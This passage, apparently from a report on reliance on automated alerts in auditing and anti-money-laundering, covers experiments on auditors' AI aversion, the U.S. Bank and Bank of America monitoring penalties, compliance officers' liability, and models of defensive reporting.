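More recent experiments suggest that auditors may discount AI to protect their view of their own competence. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors. Participants ranked their professional skills, mostly putting analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest.

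Next, they judged a discount rate that a client wanted to use to estimate an asset's fair value, roughly what the asset would sell for today. A discount rate converts future income into present value. A payment of $1 million in ten years is worth about $463,000 today at 8%, but only $386,000 at 10%. The client's rate was aggressive, and a human specialist told the auditors so in every version of the case. The researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

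Auditors who had written about their weakest skills were more likely to discount the specialist's advice if it relied heavily on AI. They also considered the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice in this way.

According to *Study*, a University of Illinois article (Moone, 2026), the second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave more weight to AI-based advice than this group did, which suggests that the neutral group was already discounting it somewhat. Moone quotes one of the researchers calling the effects "really strong" but doesn't give their size.

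Convenience and fear of inspectors alone don't easily explain this evidence, because writing about one's strengths for a few minutes doesn't make a client more agreeable or an inspector more lenient. The exercise may give auditors the confidence to challenge a client, but then it should also have made them more willing to use advice that involved little AI. The result also counts against a fixed distrust of algorithms, since the auditors' attitude changed while the AI stayed the same.

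However, the writing exercise may be less useful than it sounds. The advice was good in every version of the case, so anything that made auditors more willing to accept it would have improved their decisions. A bank that tested the exercise on investigators would need to include some misleading risk scores.

### Letting auditors provide input

People might rely more on a system if they have some control over it. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* cites research from outside auditing in which users judged an algorithm more favourably when they had even a little control. It also cites a study in which users who could adjust a system's recommendations trusted it more and followed it more often.

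In *Control issues*, Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024) examined how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI for a fair value estimate. They also considered locus of control, the extent to which people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. Two auditors who provide the same amount of input could feel very different degrees of control.

Even if auditors rely more on an AI system when they have input into it, that input can make the evidence less independent. An auditor at Heartland who could choose which price indices the AI used might drop the one that the client had left out. The AI would then produce a figure closer to the client's, and the auditor would probably feel more comfortable relying on it. Bank investigators who can adjust a risk score may likewise change it to fit what they already believe about the customer. It would be safer for the bank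 to let them add facts the model lacks, such as a restaurant's new branch, and to record the score before and after.

Gies Business (2025), the University of Illinois's business school, reports on a study by Ulla and Commerford in which a firm's description of how well its AI adapts influenced trust and reliance. Firms can change a description much more easily than an algorithm, so staff have some reason to be wary of such descriptions.

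### Overreliance and newer AI tools

The experiments on Heartland and on the discount rate could not have found overreliance on bad evidence, because the AI pointed to a real weakness in the client's figure each time. Seethamraju and Hecimovic examined this risk in a qualitative study of how audit firms deal with automation bias, complacency and loss of skill. The firms planned to limit these problems by controlling how they introduced AI tools and by training early-career auditors. These plans seem sensible, but they provide little evidence of how often auditors accept a wrong answer from the AI.

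In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have proposed a study of generative AI, a newer kind of tool that includes language models. It could affect auditors differently from Amadeus, which supplied evidence about one part of an audit. A language model might also write the auditor's reasons for accepting that evidence.

Only 4% of the auditors in the Heartland experiment had worked with AI on an audit. The Controllers Council's *Why audit firms are rewriting the role of the modern accountant* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that accounting firms now rely more on AI agents for routine tests of items such as payroll and revenue contracts. As auditors gain experience with these systems, they may get used to them and rely on them more, or see them make mistakes and rely on them less.

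The Heartland auditors also judged a single estimate from a system they had never used. An investigator who has closed hundreds of false alerts has much more reason to doubt the next one than these auditors had to doubt Amadeus. The personal risks may also differ. An auditor who discounts the AI avoids a dispute with the client. Dismissing an alert likewise spares the customer awkward questions, but investigators may still feel safer escalating it because regulators have penalised individual compliance officers.

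## U.S. Bank's alert caps and the personal liability of compliance officers

From at least 2009 until July 2014, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software so that it could employ fewer investigators. Even then, it employed too few to review the alerts it received. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) sets out the case and imposes a $185 million penalty on the bank. In 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000.

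The case involves real anti-money-laundering staff, but it is mainly evidence about their managers. It matters for reliance on alerts because managers decide which alerts investigators see, and because penalties on individuals may affect how investigators handle later alerts.

### How the caps worked

U.S. Bank was the fifth-largest bank in the country and had used Searchspace, a commercial monitoring system, since 2004. The system ran 22 rules, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most.

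Unlike an ordinary threshold, an alert cap sets a cut-off that changes with the number of transactions and the size of the bank's staff, when it should depend on risk. Suppose a rule gives each wire transfer a score, and the bank reviews only the 500 highest-scoring transfers each month. In a quiet month, the 500th transfer might score 60, so a customer whose transfer scores 70 gets an alert. In a busy month, 800 transfers might score above 70, and the same customer would get no alert. In internal notes, a U.S. Bank employee described the number of alerts that staff worked on as "based solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk.

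The bank also blocked further alerts on an account for 90 days after an alert, even if that alert had led to a suspicious activity report. A 2013 review of just three of the bank's rules concluded that this block had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that were worth pursuing. There is still a case for limiting repeat alerts, which seem to make hospital clinicians less receptive to alerts.

Many of the alerts the system did produce went unread. A June 2013 review of wire transfers found that the system had flagged over 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

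Investigators at U.S. Bank never saw the suppressed alerts, so we can't say that they trusted or distrusted them. The European bank's model also kept some alerts from investigators, but only those it had rated low risk, whereas U.S. Bank could suppress an alert just because the month's quota was full.

The caps may even have made the software look better to investigators, as a higher threshold would, because investigators would see fewer false alerts and would not see the missed cases.

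Some branch employees noticed suspicious activity without help from the software. Between 2009 and 2014, non-customers could send money through Western Union at the bank's branches, and the software didn't monitor these transfers. Employees referred some of the transfers to the compliance department, as US examiners expect, but the department didn't investigate the referrals until June 2013. A consultant later concluded that, as a result, the bank had failed to file about 77 reports between June 2009 and December 2011.

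### What the bank knew

The bank had good evidence that the caps were hiding suspicious activity. From 2007 to April 2012, its investigators reviewed samples of the alerts that fell just short of the limits, which the bank called below-threshold testing. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) that the share that deserved a report was regularly over 25% and as high as 80%.

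U.S. Bank had chosen not to review these alerts, yet a rate of 50% is more than ten times the roughly 4 reports per 100 alerts that large US banks filed in 2017.

Some of the staff wanted the bank to review more alerts, so they may have filed reports on the test cases too readily. But an outside consultant later sampled 68 accounts that the rules had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the limits, and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). Given the small sample, the true share was probably between a quarter and a half, which is still very high.

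The bank responded by ending the tests. In a December 2009 memo, its anti-money-laundering officer had already warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could argue that the test results called for reviewing more alerts. The memo projected a 47% increase in alerts. In April 2010, the anti-money-laundering officer asked to discuss hiring more people, but the bank still had only about 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. It also lost some investigators because it paid them less than its competitors did.

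The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, warned it several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. The bank took steps to hide the caps from the OCC. After a new anti-money-laundering officer emailed concerns about the Western Union transfers in December 2012, the chief compliance officer reprimanded the new officer for putting them in writing. In 2013, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote that the programme was using "smoke and mirrors" to deceive the OCC. That year, the chief compliance officer deleted the references to alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

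When the bank reviewed old transactions, it generated 24,179 new alerts and filed 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of these reports, covering over $318 million, to suppressed alerts. Most of the others concerned the Western Union transfers. The bank was under investigation by then, so it had a strong reason to report anything doubtful. But each review covered only about six months, so the full number of missed reports was probably much larger.

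Better alerts would not have fixed everything, because in at least one case the bank did little even after an investigator read the evidence correctly. In September 2011, the investigator looked into Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday lending business, and told supervisors that he "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed some of his accounts but left others open, and another $176 million from the business flowed through them. It filed no report on him until prosecutors sent a subpoena in November 2013.

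U.S. Bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million, including a $75 million OCC penalty, to settle with the prosecutors. The bank paid $70 million of FinCEN's penalty to the Treasury, and the settlement payments covered the rest. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018), the bank had 228 people by 2018 whose jobs included investigating alerts. Regulators are still concerned about monitoring thresholds, and Bank of America received a penalty over its thresholds in 2026.

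### Who can be personally liable

FinCEN penalised LaFontaine for failing to prevent the bank's violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and he had received the memos about overstretched staff.

US authorities had already established that they could pursue a compliance officer personally. Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money transfer company, from 2003 to 2008. FinCEN assessed a $1 million penalty against him in December 2014 and sued to collect it. Haider argued that the duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme falls on companies, not individuals.

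In *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Haider* (2016), the federal court in Minnesota disagreed. The section that creates the duty mentions only financial institutions, but the law's general penalty section covers any "partner, director, officer, or employee" who wilfully breaks it. The court let the case continue without deciding whether Haider had done anything wrong.

He settled in 2017, paying $250,000 and accepting a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters, according to *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*. He admitted that he had left most of a group of 49 Canadian outlets open after the fraud department recommended closing them. The sales department had resisted the closures, although the 49 outlets accounted for about 58% of the reported fraud on MoneyGram transfers to Canada over six months.

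Haider also admitted organising the programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally didn't receive the fraud department's figures on each outlet. This resembles what happened at U.S. Bank. An analyst who doesn't know that an outlet has had dozens of fraud complaints may reasonably see nothing suspicious in its next transfer.

LaFontaine and Haider were senior managers, and FinCEN didn't penalise either of them for misjudging an alert. Investigators are employees, so the American penalty section could apply to them, but only for wilful violations, which FinCEN defines broadly to include reckless disregard and wilful blindness. An investigator who reads an alert carefully and makes an honest mistake has shown neither.

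British law is harsher on an honest mistake. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, in *Part 7 Money Laundering*, people who work in a regulated business can commit an offence by failing to disclose money laundering that they know about, suspect, or have "reasonable grounds" to know about or suspect. If an investigator in London sees a salaried nurse making large weekly cash deposits and closes the alert because he sincerely suspects nothing, a court could still decide that the deposits gave him reasonable grounds for suspicion.

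Failure to disclose carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Kingsley Napley (2021), a London law firm, noted that prosecutions had been rare, but new guidance in June 2021 allowed prosecutors to bring a charge even when there was not enough evidence that money laundering had taken place or been planned. The Law Society's *Prosecution of ‘failure to disclose’ offences* explains that the earlier guidance had ruled out such cases.

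Another section, *Failure to disclose*, creates a similar offence for the nominated officer, who receives a firm's internal disclosures. An investigator who sends a doubtful case to that officer therefore also passes on much of the legal risk.

### Why a larger fine can make reports less useful

Fines are supposed to make banks report more crime. Takáts (2006) argues in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that excessive fines can make banks report so much that the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter.

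In Takáts's model, a bank can pay to monitor a payment, which gives it a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. The signal is usually right. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The authorities see only whether the bank filed a report, not how strong its suspicion was, and they decide how hard to investigate. If they prosecute a case of laundering that the bank didn't report, they fine the bank. They never fine it for reporting an innocent customer.

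Let a be the share of payments that are laundering and d the probability that the signal is right. The chance that a payment is laundering is then:

after a high signal: ad / (ad + (1 − a)(1 − d))

after a low signal: a(1 − d) / (a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d)

A bank that has monitored a payment reports it when:

chance of laundering × chance of prosecution × fine > cost of a report

Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 payments are laundering, and the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank gets a high signal for 90 of the launderers' payments and 990 innocent ones, so one high-signal payment in 12 is laundering. It gets a low signal for the other 10 launderers' payments and 8,910 innocent ones, so one low-signal payment in 892 is laundering. Monitoring costs $5 a payment, a report costs $100, and the authorities have a 5% chance of successfully prosecuting a case that the bank didn't report.

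With a fine of $500,000, leaving a high-signal payment unreported costs the bank an average of $2,083 (500,000 × 1/12 × 0.05). Reporting it costs $100, so the bank reports it. Leaving a low-signal payment unreported costs only $28 on average, so the bank doesn't report it. If the fine rises to $2 million, that $28 becomes $112, which is more than the cost of reporting, so the bank reports every payment.

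| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering reported | Share of reports that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 0 | None filed |
| $500,000 | Reports high signals | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% |
| $2 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The bank monitors payments just as well with the largest fine ($2 million) as with the middle one ($500,000), but with the largest fine the authorities get no benefit from the monitoring. If they have time to investigate 1,080 payments, they can find 90 cases of laundering when the fine is $500,000. When it is $2 million, they have to pick 1,080 reports at random and will find about 11 cases, the same as if the bank had reported nothing. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and then fall.

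The change is sudden in this example because there are only two signals. Real investigators have many degrees of suspicion, so their reports would get weaker gradually as the fine rose. At the costs used here, a payment with a 5% chance of being laundering is worth reporting once the fine passes $40,000. A 1% chance is enough at $200,000, and a 0.2% chance at $1 million.

Takáts suggests reducing fines or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting, and the bank would stop reporting low signals even with the $2 million fine. The model also implies, oddly, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities would investigate more vigorously and a bank that missed a case would be more likely to be fined. If the chance of prosecution rose from 5% to 20%, a $500,000 fine would be enough to make this bank report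 everything.

U.S. Bank fits the first row of the table better than the last. If about 200 extra investigators had cost $100,000 each per year (an invented figure), the bank would have saved about $100 million over five years by not hiring them. The settlement and the payment to the Treasury came to about $600 million. A manager who put the chance of getting caught at less than one in six could have expected the caps to save money. Nobody has shown that the managers made this calculation, but it illustrates why lower fines can't solve the problem everywhere.

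The model's most questionable assumption is that the authorities learn nothing from a report except that the bank was suspicious. Real reports contain names, amounts and a narrative. A report a bank files out of caution may be useless at first but valuable two years later, when a detective looks up the customer. Excessive reporting would then do less damage than in the example, although a detective gets little from a short, vague narrative.

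### Evidence for and against defensive reporting

Takáts found that American figures matched the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions increased by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

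These trends are suggestive, but they have other possible explanations. After the September 2001 attacks, the government may have moved agents and prosecutors to terrorism cases. Banks may also have filed more reports because they had better software or a clearer idea of what to look for. The prosecution figures leave out launderers whom prosecutors charged with a more serious offence.

FinCEN provided more direct evidence in 2005, when it warned, in a passage quoted by Takáts, that banks increasingly believed the way to avoid scrutiny was to file more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". FinCEN reads the reports and had no obvious reason to complain about receiving too many. Some of the specialists whom Ogbeide and colleagues interviewed also admitted flagging transactions as a precaution. This can lead banks to report innocent people, as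 when one bank reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, on a mistaken suspicion of money laundering.

The best opposing evidence is from Italy. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data on inspections and on the quality of banks' reports. They compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

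This is stronger evidence than the American trends because it has a comparison group, and it counts against the idea that official pressure produces only useless reports. It is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure helps up to a point. An inspection is also a milder threat than a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars and, unlike a fine, allows an inspector to show a bank what it is doing wrong. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) still describe excessive reporting as a crucial problem for anti-money-laundering systems. Defensive reporting probably happens, but nobody has established what share of reports it accounts for.

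### What an investigator risks

Takáts treats the bank as a single decision-maker, but an individual investigator faces a similar imbalance, because people are more likely to ask who wrongly closed an alert than who needlessly escalated one. If the police arrest a customer, the bank can look up who closed the alert on that customer and read their comment. If an investigator escalates an alert on an innocent customer, a case team may close the case, or the bank may file a report and hear nothing more.

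The model's rule still applies if the fine is replaced by the loss of the investigator's job. Suppose an investigator would work an extra 2,000 hours to avoid losing the job, and that wrongly closing an alert carries a 1% chance of being found out and dismissed. Closing an alert that has a 7% chance of being justified then means an expected loss of 1.4 hours (0.07 × 0.01 × 2,000). If escalating takes half an hour, the investigator should escalate that alert but close one with a 0.5% chance, for which the expected loss is only six minutes.

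The chance of discovery matters a lot, and it may be very small because banks rarely learn what became of a customer. It could shrink further if American banks respond to the October 2025 guidance by keeping fewer records of decisions not to report. Workload can also discourage investigators from passing on doubtful cases, since an investigator at a bank with 30 overstretched colleagues might hesitate to add to their work.

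The claim that this imbalance makes investigators escalate more is an inference. Takáts modelled banks, and Gara and colleagues measured banks' reports, so neither study shows how individual investigators respond to the fear of blame. Ogbeide and colleagues recorded that fear in interviews but didn't measure its effect on decisions.

A bank could test whether fear of blame leads investigators to escalate weak alerts. For a randomly chosen half of them, it would also record needless escalations under the investigator's name. If fear of blame is the cause, that half should escalate fewer weak alerts than their colleagues. A senior team would also have to recheck some of the alerts each group closed, in case the first group had started closing ones that should have been escalated.

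## Bank of America's monitoring thresholds and the 2026 penalty

U.S. Bank stopped testing its unread alerts when the results became inconvenient. Bank of America kept testing, but for years it did not change the threshold that the tests called into question. In October 2026, Bank of America admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act and agreed to pay a $1.2 billion penalty.

As at U.S. Bank, the evidence is mostly about managers, because the people who set, tested and paid for the monitoring decided whether to treat a lack of alerts as a sign that nothing was wrong.

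On October 13, FinCEN announced a $1.2 billion penalty against Bank of America. The OCC announced a $750 million penalty, the largest in its history, but FinCEN credits that amount against its own, which leaves $450 million to pay under FinCEN's order, according to MundoNow's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, announced a separate $11.6 million settlement the same day, bringing the total to about $1.21 billion.

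The admission covers January 2018 to July 2025. It doesn't establish what the bank's managers knew, because FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) defines "willful" broadly enough to include conduct that nobody knew was illegal.

### How alerts added up to a case

Bank of America's monitoring system, Event Processor, gave each alert points, grouped the alerts by customer and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months, according to the legal directory Legal 500's article on FinCEN's order, *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026). Investigators generally didn't receive the individual alerts.

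Suppose an unusual wire transfer is worth five points and a suspicious money-order deposit is worth one. A customer with four unusual transfers in a year reaches 20 points, and an investigator opens the file. Another customer who makes one suspicious money-order deposit every month collects only 13 points in 13 months and, if old points expire, will never become a case.

The bank's own tests repeatedly found weights of this kind. Certain high-risk factors carried one point regardless of the risk they indicated. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, add that the bank gave factors related to structuring and cash machines a weight of zero for certain "exempt" customers, so no number of those alerts could open a case.

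The threshold of 20 was "initially set by stakeholder judgment", meaning that people at the bank chose it without deriving it from data. That is reasonable for a new system, which has no results to base a threshold on, but the bank kept the threshold until December 2023.

A bank can also change how many cases it opens without changing the threshold. Cutting every weight by a fifth has the same effect as raising the threshold from 20 to 25, so a customer needs more alerts before the bank opens a case. An auditor who checked only that the threshold was still 20 would miss the change.

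### How to test below a threshold

Below-threshold testing shows a bank whether alerts that score too low to open a case include suspicious activity. Suppose another bank opens a case when a group of alerts scores at least 20 points, and over three months 4,000 groups score between 15 and 19. The bank draws 200 of these groups at random and has investigators review them like any other case. Ideally, it mixes them into the normal queue so that the investigators don't know which cases are tests.

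The investigators decide that 80 of the 200 groups call for a suspicious activity report, a yield of 40%. If the same share applies to all 4,000 groups, the bank missed about 1,600 reports. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 1,330 and 1,870.

The bank then does the same with lower scores:

| Points | Groups in three months | Reports from 200 reviews | Estimated missed reports | Reviews per report |
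|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 4,000 | 80 | 1,600 | 2.5 |
| 10–14 | 10,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5–9 | 30,000 | 2 | 300 | 100 |

If the bank lowers its threshold to 15, investigators receive 4,000 more cases and file about 1,600 more reports, which seems well worth the effort. Lowering it again to 10 adds 10,000 cases and about 1,000 reports. Lowering it to 5 would add 30,000 cases and about 300 reports, but that last estimate is very uncertain. It comes from two reports in 200 reviews, so the true total could easily be 50 or 1,000.

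The bank has to stop lowering the threshold at some point, and it should choose that point before it sees the results. It might, for example, stop once fewer than 5% of the sampled groups deserve a report. For most of the period, Bank of America had no objective false-negative tolerance, which is Legal 500's term for a limit on missed cases.

The test misses activity that earns no points, because that activity never forms a group that anyone can sample. The yield also depends on the investigators' judgment. U.S. Bank's staff may have reported too readily, but staff who fear more work might report too little.

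A bank can also repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. Suppose it tolerates a yield of 10% and the true yield is 12%. A random sample of 50 groups will still contain five or fewer reportable ones about 44% of the time, so a bank that repeats each failed test will probably pass within two or three more attempts.

### What the bank's tests found

At Bank of America, groups that scored just below 20 points had yields of 38 to 45%, according to Legal 500. This is close to the 50% average that U.S. Bank's staff found below its alert caps. At these yields, investigators would have needed to review only two or three more cases for each additional report.

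In 2021, the bank recalibrated its weights, lowering them overall, but kept the threshold at 20, which made it harder for a customer to become a case. The bank framed the exercise around "case load reduction" and described some loss of reports as "permissible".

Every threshold loses some reports, which is defensible only when the yield below it is low. The invented bank, for example, could sensibly decide not to review 30,000 groups for the sake of 300 reports. Bank of America, however, had found in its tests that the yield below the threshold was high.

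In 2023, the bank's global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps in the monitoring. The second test concluded that Event Processor was "working as intended". If the test measured yields like those above, chance is a poor explanation for the change. If the true yield were 40%, a random sample of 50 groups would show a yield of 10% or lower in fewer than one in 100,000 attempts. A bank that gets such a result should ask what changed in the method.

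The bank finally lowered the threshold in December 2023. A one-time review of past activity then found nearly 8,900 missed reports involving almost $4 billion, or about $450,000 per report. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* cautions that suspicious activity isn't proof of a crime, so we don't know how much of this money was linked to crime.

### The cost of a lower threshold

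Bank of America expected the new settings to double its investigations. The bank estimated that it would have about 16,000 more a month and need 750 more staff to handle them, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations*. That is about 21 investigations a month for each new employee, or one every working day.

At the same pace, the invented bank would need about 60 more staff to lower its threshold to 15, another 160 to reach 10, and another 470 to reach 5. A manager with a fixed budget can easily choose a threshold to fit the number of investigators, even without a written policy to do so. A threshold set this way can have the same effect as U.S. Bank's caps while looking like a judgment about risk.

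FinCEN concluded that Bank of America had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs, which is plausible. If each of the 750 people had cost $100,000 a year (again an invented figure), the bank would have saved $75 million a year, or about $450 million from 2018 through 2023.

After lowering the threshold, the bank didn't have enough staff to review the resulting alerts. Crowley and Priamursky report that in 2024 it had 200,000 system-generated alerts with no assigned investigator. The timing suggests that the new settings exposed an existing shortage of investigators. That may still have been an improvement, because an auditor can count a backlog much more easily than cases the software never opened.

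Two Lowenstein Sandler articles describe another of the OCC's findings differently. According to Crowley and Priamursky, between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity that the system captured from 2019 to 2023 was never sent for investigation. *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) instead uses those percentages for the share of potentially suspicious activity that the bank did not report. It attributes the missing reports to having too few investigators for the open cases and to software that failed to create a case.

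Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm, relied on the same software. AML Intelligence reports that Merrill investigated only groups with scores of at least 20, although its internal analyses showed that some lower-scoring groups would lead to reports if investigated. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates brokers, ordered Merrill to pay $7.5 million in June 2026. A doubtful threshold can therefore spread to other firms that use the same system, even though their customers may carry quite different risks.

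### Cases that began outside the bank

For several years, more than a third of Bank of America's investigations began with a law enforcement inquiry, a subpoena or another outside event. In a press release quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Bank Of America Fined $1.2 Billion For Failing To Report $5 Billion* (2026), the Treasury said the bank had "effectively outsourced to third parties" much of its detection work.

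Banks should respond to law enforcement inquiries, and some inquiries will always reveal customers whom the software missed. But if a bank waits for a subpoena before reporting a customer, the police already suspect that customer, and the report may tell them little. Bank of America's customer risk ratings also tracked subpoenas more than the bank's own assessment, so a launderer whom no one was investigating could appear low-risk.

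Subpoenas provide evidence that banks usually lack about customers their software missed, and it comes from outside the bank. For each customer named in a subpoena, a bank could check whether its system had already opened a case. If the system had done so for only 30 of 100, the bank would have good reason to look for gaps. The result wouldn't measure its misses precisely, because the police don't choose customers at random. This check could also find activity that earns no points, which below-threshold testing can't.

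Money orders were one such gap. Event Processor provided only limited monitoring of deposits of negotiable instruments, such as checks and money orders. Tens of billions of dollars in these deposits by high-risk customers went effectively unmonitored, and the bank didn't distinguish money orders from the other instruments.

### A customer that compliance staff wanted to drop

Staff did notice a problem with two online car auction businesses that received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. The money orders formed about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million in total, with an average of about three money orders and $3,000 per group. Many groups contained sequentially numbered money orders in round amounts totaling just under $3,000, the level at which identification requirements apply. About a third of the groups had links to the US southwest border.

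The pattern matched a known form of trade-based money laundering, in which criminals buy cars with illegal income and export them. The two customers also received nearly $1 billion in suspicious wire transfers, mainly involving Georgia, Belarus and other former Soviet countries.

In 2022, compliance staff recommended closing one customer's accounts. They pointed out that the bank had opened more than 100 money-laundering cases on the customer and still didn't understand where its money came from. The team that managed the relationship objected, calling it "a large and valued client". In March 2023, the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead of closing the accounts. The matter also went to the bank's top anti-money-laundering officer and the head of the business line, but the risks persisted.

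Keeping the customer was not necessarily wrong. FinCEN noted that a bank can monitor a customer more closely or restrict the products the customer uses. Bank of America could, for instance, have refused further money orders from this customer. But the suspicious deposits to the two businesses continued until May 2025, more than two years after the plan.

The staff had more than 100 cases on one customer and reached a clear recommendation, so a lack of alerts can't explain this part of the case. As with the payday lender at U.S. Bank, better alerts would have helped little, because the people who could act on the evidence had a reason to keep the customer.

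### Too much trust in software, or too little money for staff

Crowley and Priamursky, who write for private fund managers, treat the case mainly as a warning about automation. They argue the bank invested in technology without updating its staffing, audits, monitoring and training to match. They acknowledge it is unclear whether the bank used AI, but reason that if a rule-based system with readable logic could fail for nearly seven years, an opaque one might do worse.

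There is evidence for this view. The bank left gaps in its coverage of money orders, and many transactions with the hallmarks of Chinese money-laundering networks went through even after it had lowered its thresholds. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the OCC found that compliance staff lacked the necessary skills and that internal audit missed long-standing problems. People who don't understand a system are less likely to notice what it misses. OFAC also blamed poorly calibrated sanctions alerts for some of the 475 apparent violations it found.

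The software also gave too much weight to old decisions. It automatically released a payment if the alert matched criteria that an analyst had previously cleared as a false positive. Suppose an analyst decides in March that a recipient merely shares a name with someone on a sanctions list. If the match relies on the name alone, the software could apply that decision to a June payment to the person who really is on the list, and the bank, relying on the software, would release it without anyone reviewing it.

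But these findings don't explain the main threshold. The bank's validation reports repeatedly flagged the weights and the high yields below 20 points. The OCC found that the bank had known for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators. The talk of "case load reduction", the repeated test and the estimated savings suggest that managers were trying to limit the work. The Treasury similarly concluded that the bank "prioritized its revenues and minimized the impact on its required compliance resources".

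Judged by its actions, the bank relied too heavily on Event Processor, because it assumed that nothing needed investigating when the system raised no alert, and that assumption was often wrong. But managers who had read the test results had little reason to trust the system. They could rely on it without trusting it, because acting on any distrust would have required hundreds of new investigators. Students in laboratory experiments became warier of assuming all was well when an alarm didn't sound once they discovered that it missed things, but they didn't have to pay anyone to check.

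"The bank knew" combines the knowledge of testers, managers and executives, who may not all have known the same things. An executive who saw only the 2023 conclusion that the system was "working as intended" may have sincerely trusted it. If people at one level decide to save money and the bad results don't reach the people above them, those people can rely too much on the technology.

The emphasis in the regulators' account also reflects their role as the bank's opponents, although the bank admitted FinCEN's statement of facts. Business Today's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty* prints a statement in which the bank said it had invested billions of dollars in technology and "dedicated thousands of employees to combat financial crime". The bank also said it was "far along" with the work that regulators had asked for.

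The spending may well be real, but it doesn't disprove the finding about the threshold, because a bank can spend billions on monitoring and still choose settings that keep its queue short. The claim of progress also fits poorly with the OCC's finding that the bank had completed few of the significant steps it needed to take after the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) demanded a better compliance programme. However, the OCC's criticism partly concerned months before October 2026, so the bank may have made more progress by then.

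On this evidence, the choice about resources better explains the threshold, while poor understanding of the software better explains some of the gaps in coverage. The two problems need different remedies. FinCEN requires the bank to hire an outside consultant to assess whether its monitoring technology works, which should help find activity the software overlooks. But the bank already had test results showing that its threshold was too high, so the consultant's findings will make a difference only if they reach someone who can lower the threshold and hire people to handle the extra cases.

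## European and United States rules on human review of automated alerts

The rules that U.S. Bank and Bank of America broke covered their monitoring programmes as a whole. American regulators mostly check whether a bank's programme works, and let the bank decide which alerts a person reads. The European Union has named certain decisions that a bank may not leave to software alone. That rule relies on human reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, and a large European experiment gives reason to doubt that they will.

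### Decisions that European banks can't leave to software

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (2024/1624) applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) allows banks to adopt decisions that come from automated processes, including AI systems, on three conditions (European Union, *Article 76 Processing of personal data*, 2024). The system may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's customer due diligence rules, which govern how a bank checks who its customers are and what they do. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention". The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

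The second condition covers fewer decisions than people might expect:

| Decision | Does Article 76(5) require human intervention? |
|---|---|
| Opening, refusing or ending a customer relationship | Yes |
| Carrying out or refusing a one-off transaction for someone without an account | Yes |
| Increasing or reducing the checks on a customer | Yes |
| Closing an alert and changing nothing else | Not listed |
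| Filing a suspicious activity report | Not listed |

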